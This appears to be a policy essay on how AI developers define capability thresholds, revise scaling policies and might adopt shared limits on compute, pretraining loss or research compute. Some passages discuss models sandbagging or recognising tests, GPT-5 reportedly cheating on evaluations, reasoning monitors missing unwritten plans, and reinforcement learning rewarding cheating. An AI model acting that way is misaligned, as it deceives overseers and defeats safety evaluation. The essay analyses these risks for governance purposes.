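A developer can partly solve this problem by publishing scores at several budgets, including very large ones. But then the definition of a capability level needs to specify a token budget as well as a capability. Otherwise, two companies could test the same model against the same wording, and one could find it above the level and the other below because one allowed 20 times as many tokens. The proposal to halt OpenAI's development once a model could do half of all two-month tasks would also need to specify a large token budget. AISI found that the tokens required rise as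 a power of the time a task takes a human, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, and that week-long tasks already take billions. A task eight times as long would take about four to eight times as many tokens.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, perhaps because a good score would lead its developer to restrict it. A bigger token budget would not raise the score, because the model would still be holding back.

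In 2025, METR checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was strategically underperforming on its tests by using AI to review the reasoning that the model wrote while working. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so, but that it had often cheated. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether METR's results were misleading. The AI review depends on the quality of the model's written reasoning, and it would miss a model that had learned not to write down plans to underperform.

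Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its misalignment section, the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Nobody has shown that this has caused evaluators to miss a model crossing a capability level. But it makes a low score even weaker evidence that a model is below the level, because evaluators must now consider whether a model that fails lacked the ability, the budget or the inclination to succeed.

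### How the companies changed their policies

Developers have revised their levels and the consequences of reaching them as their models improved. The main changes to the text were these.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model could be released only if safeguards reduced its risk to "medium" | A High model needs sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
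| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covered theft by employees, with an exception for those working for a foreign state | It no longer covered employees with access to systems that process the weights |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if a rival passed a level without equivalent ones | Published plans and risk reports, with a promise to delay that depends on what competitors do |
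| Anthropic, April 2026 | The AI research level meant compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The same, with a clarification that this means the pace of progress and not researchers' productivity |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A doubling of the pace of progress | A doubling compared with both the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace before it |

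A company can have good reason to change its policy. Nobody in 2023 knew how to describe these abilities precisely, and correcting a bad definition is better than keeping it. A revision looks like learning if the company can point to something it has found out and the new text could sometimes require it to act sooner. If the new text only ever lets the company do more, and is adopted just as the old one was about to restrict it, the revision looks like retreat.

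The May 2025 change fits the description of a retreat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) open with the same public commitment, but Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard. It took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard. Anthropic could reply that ASL-3 was meant to stop ordinary criminals, who seldom have someone inside the company with that kind of access. This is a fair argument for a modest standard, but it applied equally in March, and the obvious change since then was that the company now had to comply.

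The April 2026 revision looks suspicious at first, because it ruled out the reading that was easier to meet. The calculation below shows how much easier. In Anthropic's example, a doubled pace turns a ninefold gain in a year, threefold each from compute and algorithms, into an 81-fold one. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the rest:

81 / 3 = 27 = 3³

Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as usual. Cotra assumes for simplicity that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Labour then has to speed up by the square of the improvement, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required speedup at four to nine times, and perhaps ten today because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

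Models would therefore have reached a threshold of doubled productivity far sooner. In the Opus 4.5 survey of November 2025, the median heavy user already reported a twofold speed-up. But two years of progress in one plainly describes pace, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the natural reading of the old wording. Anthropic explained the change openly, having made it after readers pointed out the ambiguity. The revision was a correction, although it left the company without an earlier warning when researchers' productivity doubled.

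The July revision in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is harder to judge. Requiring a doubling against two baselines instead of one can only make the level harder to reach. But the policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling that it only expects, and the company declared the level met four months later. A company trying to avoid a level by redefining it would be unlikely to declare the level met based on a forecast.

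It might do so if reaching the level no longer brought demanding requirements, which is why the February 2026 rewrite matters most. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress needed, at a minimum, security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing its weights. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy such a model if it could not provide the required safeguards. When Anthropic reached the successor to that level in November, it wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

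Anthropic has plans for this stage. Zinner describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic also intends to do ambitious security research and systematically check whether its models are aligned. Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and is considering a change of policy to preserve human control. These measures could prove valuable, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop.

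When Anthropic announced the rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argued that the science of evaluation was too weak to show definitively whether a model had passed a level, and that one company could not achieve some of the protections for higher levels alone. It had learned the first point from experience. The rewrite also improved disclosure by introducing regular risk reports with outside review. Without them, METR would probably not have had the August report that it criticised.

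Anthropic's new policy was a retreat from its earlier promise to stop, though an honest one. The 2025 policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability level, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Otherwise, Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Its new promise to delay applies only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are being careful too, which may be the most a company can credibly offer when it expects the others to continue. But uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a line is no reason to weaken the required response to crossing it. In May 2025, Anthropic handled the same uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway.

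OpenAI's clause about rivals is close to the exception in Anthropic's older policy, and it requires OpenAI to announce any adjustment publicly. OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026 and has promised to revise its framework again. The framework now says that development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI removes that rule in its first revision after a model reached that level, it will be hard to see the change as a correction.

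### What outside evaluators can make known

A promise to hold back if rivals do depends on companies knowing where the others stand. One outside reviewer, METR, has quickly gained more access to Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report. Anthropic still had the right to veto or redact any part of the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, though it did neither. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether redactions had affected its evidence.

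Five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, METR used this access to tell the public that the company had been close to the threshold in July, and perhaps over it. Anthropic had not disclosed this in its own reports, though it had warned of it in a filing on 2 November. A company's claim in a prospectus that it is about to accelerate its research can sound like advertising, and METR made the claim much more credible because it was unpaid and had seen the internal data.

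Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several limits on METR's independence. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

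Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That reason is self-serving but probably also true. Details of how AI speeds up research at one company would be useful to its competitors, and publishing them could bring on the race that a capability level is meant to slow. Evidence that would convince a rival that Anthropic had crossed a capability level might also help the rival cross it.

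An evaluator can solve part of this problem, because rivals who trust its verdict don't need to see the evidence. A short public statement that a named company has or has not crossed an agreed level would reveal little about its methods. METR came close to this in November, but "plausible" is a weaker signal than yes or no. The public learned of the crossing itself from a paragraph in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Even a clear verdict would have mattered only if somebody acted on it, and neither OpenAI's policy nor Google DeepMind's requires the company to slow down when a rival crosses one of the rival's own levels.

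## Common limits proposed for slowing frontier development

Company policies seldom require a developer to slow down because a rival has crossed a capability level, so several people have proposed limits that all the leading developers would observe together. Competitors can rely on such a limit only if each can see how close the others are to it and check what they report. They also have to accept the limit, although it will burden some of them more than others.

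### A growth target modelled on 2°C

In 2023, Cleo Nardo proposed that humanity should hold the growth of AI training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.2 of one is a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58. The largest permitted run would grow by 58 per cent a year and double about every 18 months, at a time when the largest actual runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. The limit on training compute C in year Y is

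log10(C) ≤ 24 + 0.2(Y − 2022)

This gives a limit of 10^24 operations in 2022 and 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026, still below the EU's threshold. The limit reaches 10^26 only in 2032. It would not allow a training run of 2.8 × 10^25 operations, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, until early 2029. Since GPT-4 already existed, the target would in effect have banned larger runs for about six years.

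Nardo based the AI target on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement. It was likewise a number for governments, companies and individuals to converge on before agreeing on any law or treaty. Nardo deliberately left open how to measure a training run.

Nardo also chose the starting year deliberately, fixing the line to 2022, a "Schelling date" that stalling could not move. If the limit had started at the size of the largest run on the day negotiators signed, anyone who wanted a looser limit could have dragged out the talks, because a year's delay would have raised the whole line fourfold. Any past year would have prevented this, but 2022 was the most recent complete one.

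The figure of 0.2 came from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. One reader noted that it roughly matches the rate at which training compute grew before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. It is also slightly faster than the rate at which chips improve. Under a slower limit, the world would build up a growing stock of computing power that nobody was allowed to use for a large run, and the first developer to break the rule could use it to leap ahead. Another reader suggested a figure like 50 per cent instead, because 0.2 is a round number only to people who think in logarithms.

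Critics also objected that any company without a model as large as GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The comparison is weak, because those powers could threaten other countries with embargoes or war, and OpenAI had no similar threat to make. Even so, several countries stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

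The target would also have slowed progress less than it appears to. If algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow 4.7- to 9.5-fold a year under the target, compared with 12- to 24-fold if the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the target cuts annual growth by only about a third.

Rivals could judge each other's compliance only if they knew how much compute each had used, and public estimates have been poor. The fixed date stops negotiators from gaining by delay, but the target becomes more demanding each year that nobody adopts it. By 2026, a developer joining the scheme would have had to stop training even models many times smaller than the ones it was already selling.

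### A treaty that bans runs above 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to halt work on superintelligence until someone can do it safely, has drafted an international agreement with even stricter limits. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how its staff chose those limits.

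| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No need to declare it |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developer declares it and gets approval in advance; inspectors monitor it and can pause it |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Ban |

People could keep using existing models of any size and post-train them within the limit of 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and change the thresholds later.

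MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but thinks that tests of a finished model may come too late. It argues that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Scaling laws don't answer the question, because they predict loss, which must still be linked to real abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the driver should brake.

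MIRI's proposed ban applies well below the frontier, at 10^24 operations. A training run at that limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's comparison models, the near-frontier DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. MIRI does not yet consider today's models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10^24 operations will by then achieve what takes 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 now. If it improves sixfold a year, the same run will achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^25 now after two years.

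To address later improvements, the draft also restricts research. Inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. This closes a gap in Nardo's target, but deciding whether a training method is new is much harder for an inspector than counting operations.

Low limits are also harder to check. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is difficult to hide. Sixteen H100 chips, the smallest cluster that the agreement would monitor, would need 730 days to reach 10^24, long enough that somebody might notice. By Clark's figures, they could reach 10^22 in about nine days. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters that small. MIRI chose 10^22 mainly so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not break the rules by accident.

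Under MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, leading companies could keep selling their current models but would have to give up training successors, and countries that are behind would have to stay there. Governments might accept that if they came to fear superintelligence more than they feared each other. MIRI isn't attached to the particular numbers, and its arguments support "well below the frontier" better than 10^24. Someone slightly more or less worried about the uncertainty over where danger begins could defend 10^23 or 10^25 with the same arguments.

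### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, who works at a leading developer, proposed limiting how well a model predicts text instead of how much compute is used to train it. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so pretraining loss can serve as a shared measure of general intelligence whether people or AI systems did the research. Loss also falls when a developer finds a more efficient pretraining method, so a limit on loss would account for such improvements, which a compute threshold does not count.

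OpenAI published scores for 13 models on the same sample of its own code. In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan compared some of these scores with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
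| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | – |

Extrapolating from this curve, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well at that stage, and models to recognise tests more often. At the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the pace of the preceding years, it would have taken roughly three.

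Pachocki wants developers to agree, before anyone uses such a model, on how to evaluate it and how to attack its safety case. He also proposes limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Each limit would have its own condition, and developers would agree on the next limit in the same way.

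The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a proposed limit. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should start. Developers looking for a value that stands out would find one inside the range. A loss of 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which means a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. That value is more distinctive than any power of ten in the compute laws, but it falls in this range only because of the code OpenAI tested on and how its models divide that code into tokens.

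The condition for going further is much less exact than the measure. A company that wanted to continue could call its next monitoring tool a successor, and its rivals would have no obvious grounds to disagree. Commenting on the proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, developers would have to choose between stopping for a long time and accepting weak evidence.

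### Making the scores comparable

Anthropic's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Within hours of the proposal, Davidmanheim noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 800 for each. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average is 0.80 per token. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 1,250, its average is 0.64. The second model then appears to have passed a limit of 0.68, while the first, which is equally capable, can still be improved before reaching it.

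Three OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy to calculate, since evaluators can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim also complained that companies acting in good faith don't leave it to others to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different text, each using its own code, so Kaplan cautions that readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset for everybody (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project). The third party would have to keep the text out of every company's training data and probably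 replace it from time to time. Each replacement would shift the scores, so it would also have to recalculate the limit. Both problems look solvable, but the limit would no longer be a fixed, memorable number like 0.70.

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the curve. OpenAI measured loss on code, and newer models train on more code, so their scores might exaggerate how much they have improved overall. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase reports some concern that the scores don't account for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested other models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the choice of test data made little difference to the results.

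A developer could also raise its model's loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z.

An auditor would notice that one, but a company could use a subtler method. It could take a model with a loss of 0.66 and make it less confident by shrinking every probability by 5 per cent and spreading the freed probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model's first choice for the next token would never change, but its loss would rise by up to 0.05, to about 0.71. An auditor with access to the model could find and reverse this too, but only by looking for it.

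Some cases would be unclear even when the developer is honest, for example if a company began training models to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They expect auditors to catch gross cheating and developers to improve the standard as they go. Davidmanheim adds that pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, which seems right, since it is much easier to do badly on a capability test on purpose.

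Rivals can at least see the measure, because OpenAI published its curve even though this showed competitors where it stood, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later. Pachocki's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed common limits and linked them to a White House accord in which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards. But a published curve shows only what the company chose to measure, and the proposal names no one to check it.

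### What a limit on loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but their index scores are 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Most of these differences come from post-training and longer reasoning, and loss reflects neither. A rule barring losses below 0.90, adopted when GPT-4o was new, would have allowed o1 and o3 but stopped GPT-4.5.

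Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea, and he proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues think omitting these advances makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, since developers could adopt a limit on loss first and add limits on post-training later. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the limit. If so, a limit on loss alone might not prevent the outcome it is most needed to stop.

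Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers let anyone download the trained parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their sizes ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, adjusted for its tokenizer, and fitted an equation of the form

index score = a − b × loss + c × release date

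where a, b and c are constants. The constant c gives the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group were improving by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 per cent, with an interval of 35 to 75.

Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models, but concludes that if it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Under a cap, companies would shift effort from pretraining to post-training, which would speed up the remaining half of progress. But post-training might run out of improvements without better pretrained models to work on. Developers of open-weight models can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of the 6.9 points may come from pretraining progress at other companies, which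 a common cap would also stop.

The equation also assumes that post-training improves models steadily, which has not always been true. Scores rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, more than three years of progress at Ivanov's rate if the two versions of the index have similar scales. A limit on loss would not have delayed reasoning models, the most important advance of that period. Still, Ivanov notes that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and might be the right amount.

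Kaplan objects that a cap could push development towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than pretraining. He has a point, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can sometimes get them by cheating or by satisfying whoever grades it. A developer barred from improving its pretrained models would have a strong incentive to do more reinforcement learning. Responding to a more general version of this worry, Larsen and colleagues accept that a limit on pretraining could crowd out better measures, but think this would probably matter less than having a real standard that developers could extend. That is plausible if developers extend it quickly, but Kaplan's worry is more serious if they take two years.

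### Progress stored up behind a limit

Companies can still discover better training methods while a limit restricts the models they train. They would have good reason to keep looking, because the methods would be valuable as soon as the limit was lifted or broken. People who work on slowing AI call this store of unused progress an overhang.

If research continued at its 2026 pace, developers would accumulate enough new methods during a one-year cap to lower loss by about 0.16, twice the distance from 0.76 to 0.68. A company that abandoned the limit could use all of these methods in its next training run, as could a government or a rival that had stolen them. This makes the two-developer game worse, because the gain from crossing the limit alone grows for as long as both developers stay under it.

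Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. Developers could also raise the limit gradually, or never raise it. And almost every way of slowing AI builds up something that could speed it up later. If companies delay releasing their models, they accumulate unreleased ones, and if they use fewer chips for research, they can switch the chips back. This argument defends a lasting limit fairly well, but it is weak for a voluntary limit that any company can leave. Larsen and colleagues would much prefer a version that also restricted research into pretraining methods. Rivals would find compliance with that restriction much harder to check, because a new method can be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head.

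### Several measures at once

Kaplan agrees that developers need shared measures for slowing down, and says they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he doesn't think loss is enough as a measure. Anthropic would track the overall capability of its models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It would share data with OpenAI and others, and keep working with outside evaluators.

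These measures track the danger more closely than loss does, and they would have caught o3. Rivals could measure the first fairly well, since anyone can run benchmarks on a released model, but only the developer has the evidence for the other two. METR saw that evidence at Anthropic but could not publish most of it. It reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about them. So full disclosure might not settle whether a company had crossed a limit.

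Agreement is also harder with several measures. Developers would need a limit for each, and a rule for what happens when a model exceeds one limit but not the others. Extra details also make it harder to settle on one answer in Schelling's tax puzzle. Developers can talk, unlike Schelling's players, but they would have to bargain over another number for every measure. They could also dispute the measures themselves, since Kaplan describes the evidence behind his comparison as preliminary and circumstantial.

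### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to pass, based on five principles. Developers would assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from entirely taking over its own improvement, and would pace work at the frontier. Amodei is convinced that companies now need to slow down, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely.

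A speed limit in the ordinary sense restricts how fast capabilities advance without capping how far they can go. Companies that would refuse to stop at a particular capability level might agree to approach it more slowly. They would also accumulate less unused progress than under a fixed ceiling, because the permitted level would keep rising.

A limit on the speed of frontier development would be hard to apply because speed is hard to measure. METR spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, and its estimates of the speedup ranged from less than double to more than double. If a statute set the limit at twice the earlier pace, Anthropic and its critics could each find a reasonable calculation in their favour. A limit on something companies can count, such as the share of research that AI systems carry out unsupervised, would be easier to apply, though the count might not track speed very well.

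Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, would give rivals a way to check that the company is keeping to a limit. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them before asking for a law, and the company has begun working with them. A law would also help companies accept limits, because penalties could make holding back worthwhile for a company that doubted its rivals would do the same.

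American penalties would not reach Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to seek international coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. A Chinese company might see little reason to accept a speed limit proposed by a country that is also trying to keep it behind. Amodei could reply that the controls let American companies slow down with less risk, since a rival short of chips is less likely to overtake them. That gives China no reason to adopt a limit, though it may make Congress more willing to pass one.

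### A cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project would limit what companies do with their chips. Under the scheme set out by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, each company would do the following:

1. Log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long.
2. Convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
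3. Use AI and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it helps to make models more capable.
4. Publish the shares, which an independent auditor would verify.
5. Keep the share for capabilities research below a cap.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for other research, such as safety work. If it cut capabilities research to about 20 per cent, it could use 51 per cent for serving customers and 11 per cent for other research. They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They expect this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare a more durable measure, such as MIRI's treaty.

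Lowering research's share of compute from 64 to 15 per cent causes only a short delay. It cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, so if a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the old level in just over a year. The company would still be well behind where it would otherwise have been, but a fixed percentage allows more research compute as the company buys more chips.

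Unlike a limit on loss, this cap covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining and slows the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute to test them. Companies would accumulate unused chips that they could quickly return to research, but they would not have a stock of better methods ready to apply.

If a lab published the percentage of its compute that goes to each use, rivals could see it, and politicians and journalists could understand it more easily than a loss of 0.69. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

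Auditors would find the classification harder to check. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps with safety, and any customer conversations that later become training data. They admit the definition has many edge cases. A company could describe an experiment as safety research, and an auditor would have to understand the experiment to dispute that. A company could also run jobs on chips it left out of the log, although data centre rentals, chip purchases and electricity use leave records elsewhere.

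Companies might accept a cap on research compute more readily than the other ceilings, since they could keep all their chips and sell the compute they no longer used for research. Their size would affect how readily they accepted it. If the cap were 15 per cent of each company's compute, a company with four times as many chips would be allowed four times as much research. A smaller rival that now competes by devoting a larger share of its chips to research would lose its main way of catching up. It could ask for a cap in chip-hours instead, which would be fairer to small companies but would give the largest the same reason to refuse.

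## Do arbitrary lines coordinate better than nuanced standards?

Several of the limits proposed in late 2026 involve a trade-off between a measure that rivals can read easily and one that tracks danger closely. People who favour the readable measure often concede that the exact number is arbitrary. They argue that developers would still do better with it than with a careful standard that each of them interprets differently. The argument depends on four premises:

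1. People coordinate better around a line when they know exactly where it is.
2. An arbitrary line works as well as a well-founded one, provided that no other line stands out more.
3. Misclassifying some models costs less than the coordination is worth.
4. The line stays in place long enough for people to rely on it.

Hardly anyone has tested these premises on AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory games, climate diplomacy and banking law.

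### Known and uncertain thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges of how many chips they would each buy.

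An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Each student would go home with €32.50 if the group shared the burden equally, and with €16 if it bought nothing. But a student who expected the others to buy nothing would waste money by buying chips. The game therefore has two equilibria, like the version of the two-developer game in which each developer holds only if it is confident that the other will.

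Some groups did not know the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Others did not know the threshold, which could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown figures after the students had bought their chips.

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
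|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

When students knew the threshold, about half of them bought exactly 15 chips. Two groups failed, each because a single member bought far fewer than promised.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation among the students. But their loss varied only by a factor of two, while informed people's estimates of the damage from advanced AI range from very little to human extinction. The result is therefore only weak evidence that developers who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be can still cooperate, as long as they agree on where the danger begins.

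Uncertainty about the threshold turned the students' game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each did better by leaving the expensive chips to the others. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each member, and the chip also pays each member €0.05, so the group gains €2. The buyer gets only €0.20 of that and pays €1 for an expensive chip.

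Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty that destroys cooperation. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, each chip within that range reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/R. When everyone else is doing their share, a selfish player will therefore do the same if

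15 / R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8

Cooperation should survive a range of 10 chips but not a range of 20. The researchers tested this with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
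| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145 to 155 treatment still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 20 chips, every group suffered it. The change was abrupt and came roughly where the theory predicted.

The results for a threshold of exactly 150 and for the widest range match those of the 2012 paper, so the two papers seem to share those groups and not be fully independent. But a later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, finds the same pattern in the wider experimental literature.

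### A line with no danger behind it

The students lost money because they missed the threshold, but no comparable loss occurs when a training run passes 10^26 operations. A better comparison is a companion experiment, reported in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), in which some groups had no threshold. Their members bought the same chips at the same prices, and each chip still paid everyone €0.05, but nobody could lose €15.

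Without a threshold, a group did best if every member bought all ten cheap chips, for a total of 100. Most students saw this, and 63 per cent proposed a target of exactly 100 while 65 per cent pledged exactly ten chips. Despite this obvious, round target, the groups bought 49 chips on average, and only a third of the students kept their pledges. Groups with an uncertain threshold bought 77, and those with a known one bought 151.

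A well-known target had little effect on the students unless missing it led to a loss. This is a reason to doubt that developers will stop at 10^26 FLOP just because they have all heard of the threshold. But the students met only once, and developers who deal with each other for years have more reason to keep their word.

Barrett and Dannenberg also suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to identify the danger threshold because one chosen by politicians would not have been credible. If they are right, an openly arbitrary line is harder to make credible.

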